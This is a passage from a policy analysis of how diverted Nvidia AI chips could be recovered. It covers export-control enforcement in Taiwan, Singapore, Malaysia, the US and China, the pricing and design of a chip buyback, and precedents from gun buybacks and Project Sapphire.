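If each server holds eight chips, the 56 servers contain 448 chips, or around 1,000 H100-equivalents. They make up 43% of the 130 servers in the case, a far better result than in the much larger American Supermicro case. But the 56 servers never left Taiwan, so this was an interdiction, and nothing in the report suggests that anyone recovered any of the other 74.

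Prosecutors asked for the maximum sentence of five years for four of the defendants, including the Nvidia manager, whom they accuse of authorising the release of the chips. They say some of the others made fake websites and set up a company in Japan. The Associated Press reports nine defendants, while the headline of Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives eight.

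Charges like forgery and breach of trust require that somebody lied or betrayed an employer, so they might not apply to a Taiwanese company that openly sold its own servers to a Chinese buyer with accurate paperwork. Customs officers have a similar problem, because they need a legal reason to hold a shipment and may not find the false document until the shipment has left.

Taiwan's government wants to tighten its export controls but had not done so by early November. In June, the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said work on amendments had begun but several ministries had to agree on them, according to TechNews' *AI 晶片輸中管制加嚴，經長：已著手修法會盡快處理* (2026). By October, the plan was to add AI servers and advanced chips to Taiwan's list of controlled exports. Once that takes effect, smugglers will face up to five years in prison, a fine of around $92,500 or both under the existing Foreign Trade Act,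 according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. On 4 November, Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, still described the change as something the ministry "plans".

The maximum sentence would be no longer than the one prosecutors are already seeking. The main gain would be that exporting without a permit becomes an offence in itself, so officers could stop a truthfully labelled server at the port if it lacked one. Taiwan has its own reasons for keeping advanced chips from China. It has an economic reason to follow through as well, because it made commitments on export controls in a trade agreement that also cut American tariffs on its goods to 15%.

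### Singapore

Singapore has also relied on fraud law. In February 2025, police and customs officers searched 22 premises and arrested nine people, and prosecutors charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Fraud by false representation carries up to 20 years in prison there, four times the maximum in Taiwan. Prosecutors also do not have to prove where the servers ended up, because the crime is the buyer's false statement to the supplier.

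The case has since grown. On 1 July 2026, prosecutors charged four companies, and by then authorities had seized $56 million in assets, according to Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*. Early findings were that Dell and Supermicro servers, possibly containing Nvidia chips, had gone to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. On 6 July, prosecutors brought nine more charges against Alan Wei Zhaolun, one of the original defendants. They accuse him of using over $38 million from the scheme to buy a house, according to Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*.

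In mid-November, Shi Bingzhe became the fifth person to face charges (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*). His 41 charges concern 917 servers, according to the headline of AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). If each server held eight chips, that would be about 7,300 chips, more than four times the most that American officers could have seized in Operation Gatekeeper.

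The reports from November, more than 20 months after the first charges, mention no verdict. The servers had left Singapore before the arrests, so the police could seize only what the suspects had earned. If the Straits Times gave the sum in Singapore dollars, as it normally does, the seized assets were worth a little over US$40 million, about 15% of the value of 917 servers at US$300,000 each.

Singapore's government has said that it isn't obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but that it won't tolerate companies that use their links with Singapore to get around those countries' laws. Fraud charges suit both positions, because they protect honest suppliers under Singapore's own law and don't require the government to adopt the American rules.

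### Malaysia

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit under its Strategic Trade Act to export, transship or move American-made high-performance AI chips through the country. Exporters of unlisted goods must give the authorities at least 30 days' notice if they know or reasonably suspect that the goods will be misused.

The permit requirement gives Malaysian customs officers their own reason to stop a server leaving for China, which Taiwan's officers still lacked in November. But it covers only movement across the border, and doesn't make it an offence to hold a diverted chip in a Malaysian data centre or rent one to a Chinese company over the internet. A front company that re-exports illegally may also have closed before anyone checks.

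Malaysia's trade ministry began such a check only recently. Ang reports that on 13 November 2026, 16 months after the permit rule began, the ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether anyone had re-exported chips from Malaysia and, if so, whether legally. It would have known sooner if it had regularly counted imported servers. The 30-day notice helps little because it depends on smugglers reporting themselves.

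### The licence requirement for five countries

The American licence rule of November 2026 is meant to stop diversion at a point where the United States has jurisdiction. It applies to advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

Companies headquartered in China already needed a licence for advanced chips wherever they took delivery. BIS restated this in May 2026, amid questions about whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had been able to acquire them (Quartz, 2026). The requirement did not cover a front company with a local owner on paper, so the clear violation happened only when someone in Malaysia sent the servers on to China.

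Now the exporter has to apply for a licence before the servers leave. BIS can ask who the buyer is, refuse the sale or attach conditions such as inspections. An exporter that ships without a licence risks a civil penalty even if it knew of no plan to divert the goods. The requirement also covers transfers within each of the five countries, so a Malaysian company may need a licence to sell its servers to another Malaysian company.

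A list of five countries is much narrower than the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and which would have required licences worldwide. BIS never enforced that rule and has formally withdrawn it. The shorter list burdens fewer honest buyers, but smugglers can route chips through countries that aren't on it. Eight of the servers in the Taiwanese case went through Japan, which isn't listed. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials, but probably only after a new route has become visible.

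Smugglers might also exploit the exemption for companies with an American headquarters or parent. Hao Global and Janford Realtor were both registered in the United States, and a similar company could claim the exemption for a branch in Malaysia if it hid its real owners. Exporters must report exempt sales, which gives BIS a record to check but doesn't let it refuse a sale in advance.

Governments in the region have reacted cautiously. Singapore said it was studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Thailand's vice minister for commerce told CNBC, "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment", and promised closer scrutiny of data centres. The rule's penalties may be part of the reason. The Bureau of Industry and Security may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, downgrade their status in the export control system, and put individual companies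 on the Entity List.

The rule doesn't give the United States a claim to a chip just because it was already in one of the five countries. A holder who bought the chip lawfully and keeps it there doesn't need a licence under the country requirement, though the separate rule on renting may apply.

### China

China doesn't enforce American export controls, so someone there who holds a diverted chip may be breaking no local law by owning or using it. A Chinese court would have no reason to order its return, and the Chinese government could refuse an American request for legal assistance on the ground that no crime had taken place.

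Chinese law may penalise people who help the United States recover chips. A 2018 law bars people and organisations in China from giving evidence to foreign criminal investigators without official approval. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out foreign measures that discriminate against them. In May 2025, China's commerce ministry warned that people who enforced American guidance against using Huawei's AI chips could be breaking that law. A data centre manager who quietly returned a smuggled server to an American official would be taking a serious risk.

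Under Chinese customs law, importers must declare goods and usually pay 13% value-added tax, so someone who hid a $300,000 server from customs would evade about $39,000. Customs officers could confiscate the server and treat the importer as a smuggler. But they would be enforcing China's own import rules, and an importer who declared the server and paid the tax might have committed no offence.

China's customs checks on Nvidia chips have mainly served its industrial policy. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that officials had sent teams to major ports to make sure Chinese companies stopped ordering the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, two Nvidia models for the Chinese market. The checks later widened to other advanced chips, including those smuggled in breach of American controls. It isn't clear how many chips they caught. In January 2026, Reuters reported that customs had told its agents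 not to let in the H200, just as Washington began to allow its sale.

The checks have clearly had some effect, since the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong this November needed Beijing's permission to go further. Customs officers who can hold back that many chips could probably also stop a large share of smuggled ones. But they would be enforcing China's policy of self-reliance, which only happens to match American aims, and Beijing could relax it whenever Chinese companies ran short of computing capacity.

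The Chinese government has also shown that it can get chips removed from data centres. In November 2025, Reuters reported that it had told state-funded data centres less than 30% complete to remove any foreign AI chips they had installed. But the order would not return the chips to an authorised holder. The owners could presumably sell them to a private Chinese company, which would keep them in use.

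### Where recovery is realistic

Recovery is most likely in Southeast Asian countries where diverted chips stay and are used. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia have police who can enter a data centre and governments that want more American chips. The authorities still need a ground under local law to seize the chips, such as fraud in the purchase.

Some violations could be corrected without removing any chips. If a Malaysian data centre is breaking American rules because it rents too much capacity to Chinese companies, it could drop those customers and keep its servers. Operators would resist this much less than confiscation, and they would want to remain able to buy more chips. Inspectors would have to check customer records as well as the machines, since the same customers could return through a new front company.

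Taiwan's best chance to stop diverted servers is at its own ports and airports, because its companies build the servers and most of the diverted ones soon leave the country. Ports and airports are also the best place to stop chips in Japan, which is a transit country, and in Malaysia and Indonesia when the chips are only passing through. Hong Kong is less promising because its government says it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral sanctions, and American officials have no practical way to compel it.

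China's government could recover more diverted chips than any other country's, but it has the least reason to do so for the United States. It might return them in exchange for something such as access to newer chips, but that trade would replace China's old computing capacity with better capacity. Without an agreement, only the holder of a working chip in China might have a reason to give it up, and only if someone offers more than the chip is worth there.

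## How would a government buy back AI chips?

No government appears to have run a buyback of AI chips or formally proposed one. The closest precedents are government purchases of guns and weapons-grade uranium. Researchers who design controls on AI hardware have mostly ignored buybacks. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals for AI agreements into 34 types, from satellite surveillance to kill switches, and none involves paying the people who hold the chips.

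One of those eight proposals, MIRI's draft treaty, does include payments, in a few sentences of an appendix. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes what a government could offer, but not how much it should pay, who should qualify or what should happen to sellers who had broken the law.

### Paying owners to move or sell their chips

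The treaty would require every country to gather its clusters of more than 16 H100s into monitored sites. Most owners of these clusters bought the chips lawfully, and buyback payments would encourage them to cooperate early. If a government forced them to sell, it might have a constitutional duty to pay them anyway.

A government could buy the chips and install them at a monitored site. Alternatively, the owner could keep ownership of the chips but move them to such a site and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. The government might subsidise the electricity to encourage this. It would pay less for broken chips and would certify their destruction, so that nobody could repair them and run them somewhere unmonitored.

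Letting owners keep their chips and giving them free electricity would cost a government much less than buying the chips. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so it uses around 6,100 kilowatt-hours a year if it runs constantly. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, five years of electricity would cost about $3,100 a chip, roughly a tenth of the price of a new one. Cooling, floor space and inspectors would add to the cost.

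Scher and colleagues rate compensation as very useful within a country for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s and somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000. They give it no domestic role for the largest data centres, which the authorities can easily find and monitor in place. Nobody has tested these ratings, but they make sense because small clusters are hard to detect.

Scher and colleagues also think these programmes could handle much of the work of gathering a country's chips. The programmes may reach a large share of owners, but probably not a large share of computing capacity, since the paper notes that a relatively small number of facilities hold the vast majority of AI chips.

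Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that governments start centralising chips before any treaty exists. Governments would offer tax incentives or help with infrastructure to universities, start-ups and other small owners that move their chips into large data centres. They could also build shared computing facilities cheap enough that these institutions wouldn't need their own chips. Scher and Thiergart concede that centralising chips this early may not be politically feasible.

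Owners could also keep their chips after a recall. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a census of existing chips based on chipmakers' records. Governments would then recall some of the chips and add to each one a secure processor that can prove to others how the chip has been used. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding such processors to existing hardware would take one to three years of preparation.

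Tax breaks and retrofits suit owners who hold their chips legally. People with diverted chips would have to identify themselves to benefit from either, so they would weigh the offer against the risk of being caught if they kept quiet.

### The lowest price a holder would accept

Suppose a diverted chip is worth *V* to its holder. There is a chance *p* that the authorities will catch the holder before the chip wears out, in which case they take it and impose a further penalty *F*. A holder who keeps the chip therefore has a 1 − *p* chance of enjoying its full value and a chance *p* of losing *F*. The average result is (1 − *p*)*V* − *pF*. A holder who cares only about the average will hand in the chip for anything above that amount, so the lowest acceptable price is:

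*P* = *V* − *p*(*V* + *F*)

Suppose an H100 is worth $30,000 and the penalty is $100,000. If the chance of getting caught is 2%, the price is $30,000 − 0.02 × $130,000, or $27,400. If the chance is 30%, the price is −$9,000. The holder would then be better off giving the chip up for nothing, so an amnesty without payment should be enough. The price reaches zero when the chance of getting caught, *p*, equals *V*/(*V* + *F*), where *V* is the chip's value and *F* is the penalty. In this example, that is about 23%.

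Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Buying them back at $27,400 each would cost about $3.8 billion, 20 times BIS's budget for that year, although the government could recover some of the money by reselling the chips to approved buyers. The cost could be higher. The campaign page *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* values 140,000 smuggled chips at $5 billion to $7 billion. At that valuation, with the same penalty and a 2% chance of getting caught, buying them back would cost $4.6 billion to $6.6 billion.

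Better detection lowers the price of an H100 by $1,300 for each percentage point added to *p*, which saves $182 million on 140,000 chips. That saving nearly equals BIS's annual budget, so a government planning a buyback on this scale could justify spending heavily on investigators first. Harsher penalties lower the price much less while *p* is low. When *p* is 2%, doubling *F* to $200,000 saves only $2,000 a chip.

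For chips abroad, *p* is probably very low. Tim Fist told Reuters that BIS "has no idea which chips they should be targeting" once they have gone overseas. Location checks could raise *p* in Malaysia, where local police can act on a lead, but hardly at all in China. To buy back chips in China, the United States would therefore have to offer close to their full value.

That value can be far above $30,000. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the US price. If each server holds eight chips, that is up to $425,000 a chip, compared with roughly $70,000 to $85,000 in the United States. The table applies the formula to both chips, with the penalty still at $100,000.

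| Chance of getting caught | Price of an H100 worth $30,000 | Cost of 140,000 such H100s | Price of a B300 worth $425,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $30,000 | $4.2 billion | $425,000 |
| 2% | $27,400 | $3.8 billion | $414,500 |
| 10% | $17,000 | $2.4 billion | $372,500 |
| 20% | $4,000 | $0.6 billion | $320,000 |
| 30% | Below zero | Nothing | $267,500 |

For the B300, an amnesty alone would work only if the chance of getting caught were above 81%. A penalty that rose with the chip's value would lower that threshold. If *F* were twice *V*, in line with BIS's maximum fine of twice the transaction's value, the buyback price for any chip would reach zero at a one-in-three chance of getting caught. But this would apply only to holders BIS could actually fine.

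### Limits of the formula

The formula assumes that handing in a chip is safe. If the holder thinks there is a chance *q* that officials will punish him anyway, the price rises by *qF*. With *q* at 5%, the H100 holder would want $32,400, more than the chip is worth. A holder in China would also charge for the risk of punishment at home, which a promise from the US government cannot remove.

The formula also assumes that owners decide whether to sell each chip separately. A company that trains a model on 64 chips may value the last eight far above their market price, because training would slow or stop without them. It would probably sell all of its chips or none.

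A single price would attract the holders who value their chips least. If the government offered $27,400 for any working H100, it would probably get worn and idle chips first, while companies that ran theirs around the clock kept them. To recover all 140,000, the government would have to pay everyone what the most reluctant holder demanded, or negotiate with holders individually, so the total would probably be more than $3.8 billion.

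Holders also differ in how much risk they will tolerate. A university administrator might accept much less than $27,400 to avoid even a small chance of prison, while a broker who has smuggled for years may be more willing to risk prison. The $100,000 penalty figure is a rough stand-in for prison time, lost export privileges and fines.

### Eligibility and immunity

The government could limit payment to chips diverted before a cut-off date. That date should fall before the buyback is announced, so that nobody can qualify by rushing to import chips afterwards. Officials could check serial numbers against manufacturers' records and reject chips that left the factory after the cut-off, but those records can't show when a chip crossed a border. An owner could lawfully keep a server built in 2024 in Texas, then send it abroad to qualify after hearing about the buyback. To rule that out, officials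 would need to know who held each chip on the cut-off date, and BIS has no central register of owners.

To rule out dummies like those in the Supermicro case, staff at the collection centre could switch on each chip, confirm its identity and test whether it works. They should record the serial number of every chip they pay for, in case somebody presents a copy later.

Immunity has to cover the return itself, because taking a server to a collection centre abroad can breach General Prohibition 10. BIS could issue a general authorisation for returns so that holders don't have to apply individually. The Justice Department would also need to promise not to prosecute, because BIS's permission doesn't bind prosecutors.

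Anonymous returns would reassure holders who distrust these promises. A lawyer or other intermediary could deliver the chips and collect the money without naming the client. But anonymity would make it easier for smugglers to sell their stock to the government, and officials could unknowingly pay a company on the Entity List. The intermediary could check each client against the Entity List and similar lists while keeping the name from investigators. The chip's serial number may still reveal its first buyer, so the government should specify in the immunity terms whether investigators can use the number. Investigators could, for example, agree to use it only against people other than the one who returned the chip.

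### A falling price and proof of destruction

Chips lose value, so the offer should fall on a published timetable. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. If resale prices fell at the same rate, a $30,000 chip would be worth about $23,100 after one year and $17,800 after two. The offer would have to fall faster than that, because if it only kept pace, holders would have little reason to hurry and could use the chip for another year before selling it.

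Black-market prices can also rise. On 9 November, Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, put the black-market price of a B300 system at $2.8 million. By 26 November, sellers were asking up to $3.4 million. The two figures may not describe identical systems, but an offer set in October would probably have looked too low within weeks. Linking the offer to black-market prices would be risky, because dealers could raise the offer by advertising higher prices. If the government instead paid no more than an approved buyer would, it would lose little on resale, but many holders in China would refuse to sell.

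A buyback should pay for broken chips and require proof of their destruction, because many can be made to work again. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent repair shops in China that salvage valuable silicon from the dead boards of banned Nvidia products. A holder could therefore hand in a dead board while its processor runs on another one. Inspectors should check that the processor and memory are present and watch them being destroyed.

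Under MIRI's draft treaty, a broken chip counts as a working one until the treaty's technical body certifies the chip's destruction, and nobody may sell its parts without permission. Aarne and Petrie similarly suggest sending failed units of their proposed device to a trusted facility. Destroying working chips gives up their resale value, so it makes more sense when the government can't find an approved buyer or another country wouldn't believe that the chips had stayed out of use.

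### Would a buyback bring in more chips?

If the government pays more for a chip than it costs to buy a new one and smuggle it in, dealers can profit by importing chips just to sell them to the buyback program. The offer therefore has to be high enough that holders will sell, but too low for dealers to profit from importing more. If a new H100 costs $30,000 on the black market, any price between $27,400 and $30,000 meets both conditions.

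For a B300 in China, no such price exists if the chance of getting caught is 2%. The holder wants $414,500, while a dealer could buy the chip in America for about $85,000. Even if smuggling doubled the dealer's cost to $170,000, the chance of getting caught would have to be about 49% before one price could satisfy both conditions. Below that level, only the cut-off date and the serial-number checks would keep newly smuggled chips out of the scheme.

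Repeating the scheme would make this worse. If smugglers came to expect a buyback every few years, it would work as insurance for their unsold stock. A legislature could set a closing date, but a later legislature could reopen the offer.

Sellers may also spend the money on replacements. Selling eight H100s at $27,400 each would bring in $219,200, enough to buy seven more at $30,000 each. If dealers could smuggle those seven in, the government would have spent $219,200 to reduce the country's total by one chip. A buyback would reduce total capacity much more if customs officers were stopping most new shipments, because sellers would then have to compete for chips already in the country.

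The government could reduce the problem by paying in kind instead of cash, with free electricity at a monitored site or time on a monitored cloud service. Researchers who want computing power for lawful work might accept this, but brokers and anyone who needed secrecy would not. The government could also pay in instalments, each one depending on an inspection that found no replacement chips.

The smuggler has often already taken his profit by selling the chip, and the present holder may have bought it in good faith. Some people will still object to rewarding lawbreakers at all, and their objection is stronger when the seller is a broker with a warehouse of unsold servers. Officials could exclude people who organised smuggling and limit how many chips each seller can return, but a broker might use friends to get round both rules, especially if returns were anonymous. Officials could instead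 offer holders of large stocks immunity without payment, but this would probably recover fewer chips than paying them.

### Buying chips before they are diverted

Events in November 2026 suggest that a rule change can persuade holders to sell without the government paying them. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that sellers were offering thousands of B300s after BIS restricted remote access. Two people told CNBC that the chips had been intended for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The president of GPU Mart, an online marketplace for AI hardware, said the new rule had caused the surge in offers.

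B300 rental prices also fell as Asian data centres looked for American customers (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). The rule had reduced *V* for these owners by taking away some of their best customers, while scarcity kept prices in Shenzhen high.

Unsold chips in Southeast Asia are an obvious target for smugglers, who could resell them in China for several times the American price. A government could buy them first. At up to $85,000 each, a thousand B300s would cost at most $85 million, and the government should recover most of that by reselling them to an approved cloud company. This would keep the chips from being smuggled but wouldn't remove any already in China. It would be unnecessary if private American buyers took the stock. If they didn't, buying the chips in Southeast Asia would cost far less than trying to buy them back from a data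 centre in Shenzhen.

### Holders who would refuse to sell

The holders who worry governments most have the least reason to sell their chips. A company training its most advanced model on smuggled chips might earn far more from the model than from selling the chips. A military laboratory can get money from the state instead, and its managers could face prison for handing chips to the United States.

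A cash offer might persuade a university department to hand over a few ageing servers, but it would probably not persuade a company like the $4.6 billion chip importer whose ownership C4ADS has mapped. Such a company could lose its whole business by admitting to smuggling.

Recovering chips from less dangerous holders could still help investigators. Suppose 1,000 sites in a country have undeclared clusters and the owners of 800 accept the offer. Investigators would have 200 left to find, and serial numbers on the returned chips might lead them to the dealers who sold those chips. Prosecutors could also more easily argue that anyone who kept chips after a generous amnesty did so deliberately. But if the other 200 sites held most of the computing capacity, the buyback would do little to reduce the main risk.

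### Why returned chips would not reassure a rival country

Under a treaty, the United States and China would each need evidence that the other had no secret clusters. Scher and colleagues rate compensation as "somewhat useful, but can't be relied on" for this purpose, at every cluster size from 16 to 100,000 H100s. They argue that a government could deliberately undermine its own effort to gather chips. It could pay universities and small companies to hand in theirs, publish a large total, and leave out a cluster run by its own military.

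Even if the government honestly reported how many chips it had collected, the total would be hard to judge because nobody knows how many there were to begin with. If China collected 660,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips, it might have recovered all of them, or it might have missed another 940,000 if the true number were at the top of Epoch AI's range.

Foreign inspectors could make the returns more credible. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors accompany chip transfers and check inventories. In a buyback, inspectors could also compare the returned chips' serial numbers with manufacturers' sales records. These checks would confirm that the chips were real and no longer in secret use. Scher and colleagues would look for unreturned chips through intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections that one country can demand at a suspicious site in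 another.

An American buyback aimed directly at chip holders in China would also invite the accusation that it was paying citizens to defect. Scher and colleagues warn that financial rewards for whistleblowers could look like this. The Chinese government would therefore probably have to run the buyback itself, and American officials would have to rely on the records of the government whose compliance they were trying to verify.

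## What did earlier buybacks of weapons and nuclear material achieve?

Paid return schemes have worked best where the government had banned an item and already had a list of its owners. New Zealand accounted for about 95% of the newly banned guns it had on record. Buybacks in American cities were voluntary and typically bought about one gun in 3,000. The closest precedent for buying diverted chips in China is the CIA's attempt to buy back missiles in Afghanistan, which seems to have gone badly.

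### Australia's national gun buyback

On 28 April 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later, Australia's federal, state and territory governments agreed to ban semi-automatic rifles, semi-automatic shotguns and pump-action shotguns, stop their import, and pay existing owners for them. In most states, owners had from October 1996 to September 1997 to hand them in.

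Australian officials compiled the buyback's price list from magazine advertisements, importers' recommended prices and the advice of leading retailers, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997). The governments wanted the same prices everywhere so that owners wouldn't take their guns to whichever state paid most. Dealers received the retail price of 1 March 1996 for their stock, so any later price rise didn't affect what they were paid.

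Australian owners surrendered about 640,000 guns for A$304 million, an average of A$475 each. Administration and publicity cost another A$61 million, and neither figure includes dealers' claims for lost business. The states had estimated that Australians owned 1.5 million guns of the banned types, which would mean the scheme collected 43% of them. But the estimate was weak because some states had no licensing or registration system. The Australian National Audit Office also criticised the government for running the scheme without a target.

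People also used the scheme to hand in machine guns, rocket launchers and cannon that were illegal before the ban, which the planners hadn't expected. A federal office told the states it would cover payments for these too, although the law authorising the money didn't allow it. The Northern Territory paid A$460,000 for 22 aircraft cannon, and a dealer in Tasmania received about A$2 million for five tonnes of machine-gun parts. Auditors found that at least A$7.5 million was spent on ineligible items, and Parliament had to change the law afterwards. The auditors suggested that the government could have offered these owners an amnesty without payment.

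Under American law, diverted chips are more like the machine guns than the hunting rifles, because their holders were never entitled to them. A government planning a chip buyback should decide before it starts whether to pay for chips that are held illegally.

Researchers still disagree about whether the Australian scheme saved lives. *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?* (Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson, 2021) reviews the main studies. In 2010, Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill compared states and found that collecting 3,500 more guns per 100,000 people went with a 45% to 78% fall in the firearm suicide rate. Australia had about 18 million people, so 3,500 per 100,000 is roughly what the whole scheme collected. In 2016, however, Simon Chapman and colleagues used the same approach and also found a fall in deaths that didn't involve guns. Either the buyback had wider benefits or something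 else was reducing both kinds of death. A 2015 study by Taylor and Li found that armed robberies and attempted murders fell relative to sexual assaults, which they assumed the gun supply wouldn't affect.

We can learn little about chips from these findings. A gun in an ordinary home can kill someone in a moment of despair, so collecting guns from low-risk owners may still prevent deaths. With chips, governments worry mainly about large holders, so collecting them from low-risk owners wouldn't bring a similar benefit.

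Australia is holding another gun buyback after the attack at Bondi Beach in December 2025. New South Wales has limited most licence holders to four guns and pays up to A$1,000 for each surplus gun (The Straits Times, *Australia's New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack*, 2026). The new restrictions affect up to 274,000 guns (Xinhua, *Australia's NSW to launch gun buyback scheme after Bondi Beach attack*, 2026). In the first month, owners surrendered 1,949 guns and applied to hand in another 8,946, together 4% of that total (Xinhua, *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme*, 2026). The pace may pick up in early 2027, when the state starts paying up to A$10,000 for more valuable guns, because their owners have good reason to wait until then. Only one other state or territory has joined the national scheme.

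### New Zealand's buyback

New Zealand copied much of the Australian design after a gunman killed 51 people at two Christchurch mosques in March 2019. Parliament banned most semi-automatic guns within four weeks, and the police ran a buyback from June to December. They paid licensed owners 95%, 70% or 25% of a gun's pre-attack market price, depending on its condition. Unlicensed owners could hand in guns without being prosecuted, but they got no money.

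By February 2020, gun owners in New Zealand had handed in 61,332 guns or had them permanently modified to comply with the new law, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020). The police expected to pay about NZ$120 million in compensation and up to NZ$35 million in running costs, almost double their first estimate. That comes to about NZ$2,500 a gun, including NZ$570 in running costs. Running costs would matter much less in a chip buyback, because even US$570 a chip would add less than 2% to the price of a $30,000 H100.

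The police estimated that New Zealanders had owned between 55,000 and 240,000 of the banned guns, so the scheme may have collected anywhere from a quarter of them to nearly all. ACT, an opposition party, used the highest estimate in its statement *$139m gun buyback a disaster from start to finish*. COLFO, a council representing gun owners, said that nobody would ever know how well the scheme had worked. The Office of the Auditor-General couldn't determine whether the scheme had been good value for money and recommended that the police study its effect on public safety.

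The police had much better information about military-style semi-automatics, because owners had needed a special endorsement on their licence and the police kept a record of each gun. Of the 15,037 on record, owners had handed in 10,009 by February 2020. The police were processing another 4,211, including some whose owners had applied to keep them for a permitted purpose. This left 817, or about 5%, to follow up.

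The record let the police measure compliance, and it probably improved compliance too, because the police telephoned owners directly and each owner knew that officers could come and ask about a missing gun. People who had gone through extra licensing checks were perhaps also more likely to obey the new law, which may explain some of the difference.

Three other details bear on chips:

- Unpaid amnesty brought in 8.7% of the guns. Some people will therefore give up a restricted item for nothing, although nobody knows how many unlicensed owners kept theirs.
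- About a fifth of dealers handed in guns as personal property at public events before the police managed to block this. Dealers' commercial stock earned only the wholesale price, so they had a reason to pass it off as their own. A chip broker would have the same incentive if the scheme paid ordinary holders more.
- A faulty software update in December 2019 let one user open 436 owners' records. A similar leak could send a chip holder in China to prison.

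### Voluntary buybacks in American cities

When an American city runs a gun buyback, the police usually ask no questions and pay a flat sum in cash or gift cards. Residents are not legally required to take part.

Baltimore held the first gun buyback in 1974, paying $50 a gun and collecting about 13,500. A federal agency refused to fund a continuation because anyone who could buy a gun for less than $50 could sell it to the police at a profit. A chip buyback that paid more than the market price would have the same problem.

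Ferrazares and colleagues found records of 339 buybacks in 277 cities between 1991 and 2015. Prices mostly ranged from $25 to $450, and the median buyback collected 157 guns. Using police data from 245 agencies that each served at least 50,000 people, they compared changes in gun crime in cities that held a buyback with changes over the same months in cities that didn't. They adjusted for differences such as unemployment, policing and gun laws.

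The peer-reviewed paper *Have U.S. gun buyback programs misfired?* (2025) found no fall in gun crime, gun homicides or gun suicides after buybacks. It rules out, with 95% confidence, a fall in gun crime of more than 1.2% in the first year. The 2021 version also reports a rise in gun crime of about 7% in the first two months, equal to at most two extra crimes. That rise was not statistically significant under a stricter test, so it may be chance.

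Schemes this small could hardly have had a visible effect. The median buyback collected four guns for every 10,000 people in the county. Americans own about 12,000 guns per 10,000 people, so if local ownership matched the national average, the buyback removed about one gun in 3,000. Wheeler (2022), in *gun buy back programs probably dont work*, estimates that a city scheme would have to be about 20 times larger for its effect to stand out from normal changes in crime. The studies are good evidence against spending money on small schemes, but they can't show what a large one would do.

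People who sell their guns in modest voluntary buybacks tend to come from groups with a low risk of committing crimes, and their guns tend to be older and in worse condition than average. In a 1992 Seattle buyback, the average participant was 51 years old and 17% of the guns didn't work. In New Zealand, where most owners had to hand in or modify their guns and the price depended on condition, only 2% of the guns collected were in poor condition. A voluntary chip buyback with a low flat price would probably collect worn-out chips, such as old A100s from universities.

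In 2006, Boston ran a gun buyback aimed at riskier owners. It paid $200 a gun, accepted only city residents and put its collection points in high-crime areas. All 1,019 guns it collected were handguns, and shootings fell by 30% over the next four years. But the buyback was part of a wider campaign against violence, so nobody can say how much of the fall it caused.

### Buying weapons-grade uranium

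In 1993, the director of a metal plant in eastern Kazakhstan told an American diplomat that he had uranium to sell. The plant held almost 600 kilograms, enriched to about 90%, which was enough for at least 20 bombs. The Soviet Union had made it for submarine reactors and left it there. In an operation called Project Sapphire, an American team spent four weeks in autumn 1994 packing the uranium into 448 containers, and the US Air Force flew it to the United States to be diluted into reactor fuel.

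No law required Kazakhstan to sell the uranium. It had decided to give up nuclear weapons and was joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had no use for the material. *Project Sapphire* (Kassenova, 2022) describes how the United States reimbursed the plant and gave Kazakhstan medical supplies, patrol vehicles and computers. The price is still secret, but *Political Aspects of Kazakhstan's Nuclear Policies* (Laumulin, 1995) cites estimates of $15 million to $30 million, or $25,000 to $50,000 a kilogram. Kazakhstan might have earned billions on the black market, according to *Project Sapphire* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1995).

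The United States first considered paying to guard the uranium where it was. It rejected this because the plant would have needed expensive new security and regular funding, and American officials would still have doubted that the uranium was safe. They had reason to worry, since the same plant held crates addressed to Tehran that contained beryllium, a metal used in warheads (RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*).

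The operation recovered the entire stockpile the plant had offered. Russia was thought to have 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2014), and the recovered stockpile equalled about 0.05% of that. Russia's records also badly understated what the plant held. According to Laumulin, Russia's atomic energy ministry believed the plant had only 27.5 kilograms of uranium-235 dioxide and some beryllium alloy. An official register can therefore miss a large stockpile even when a single state made all the material.

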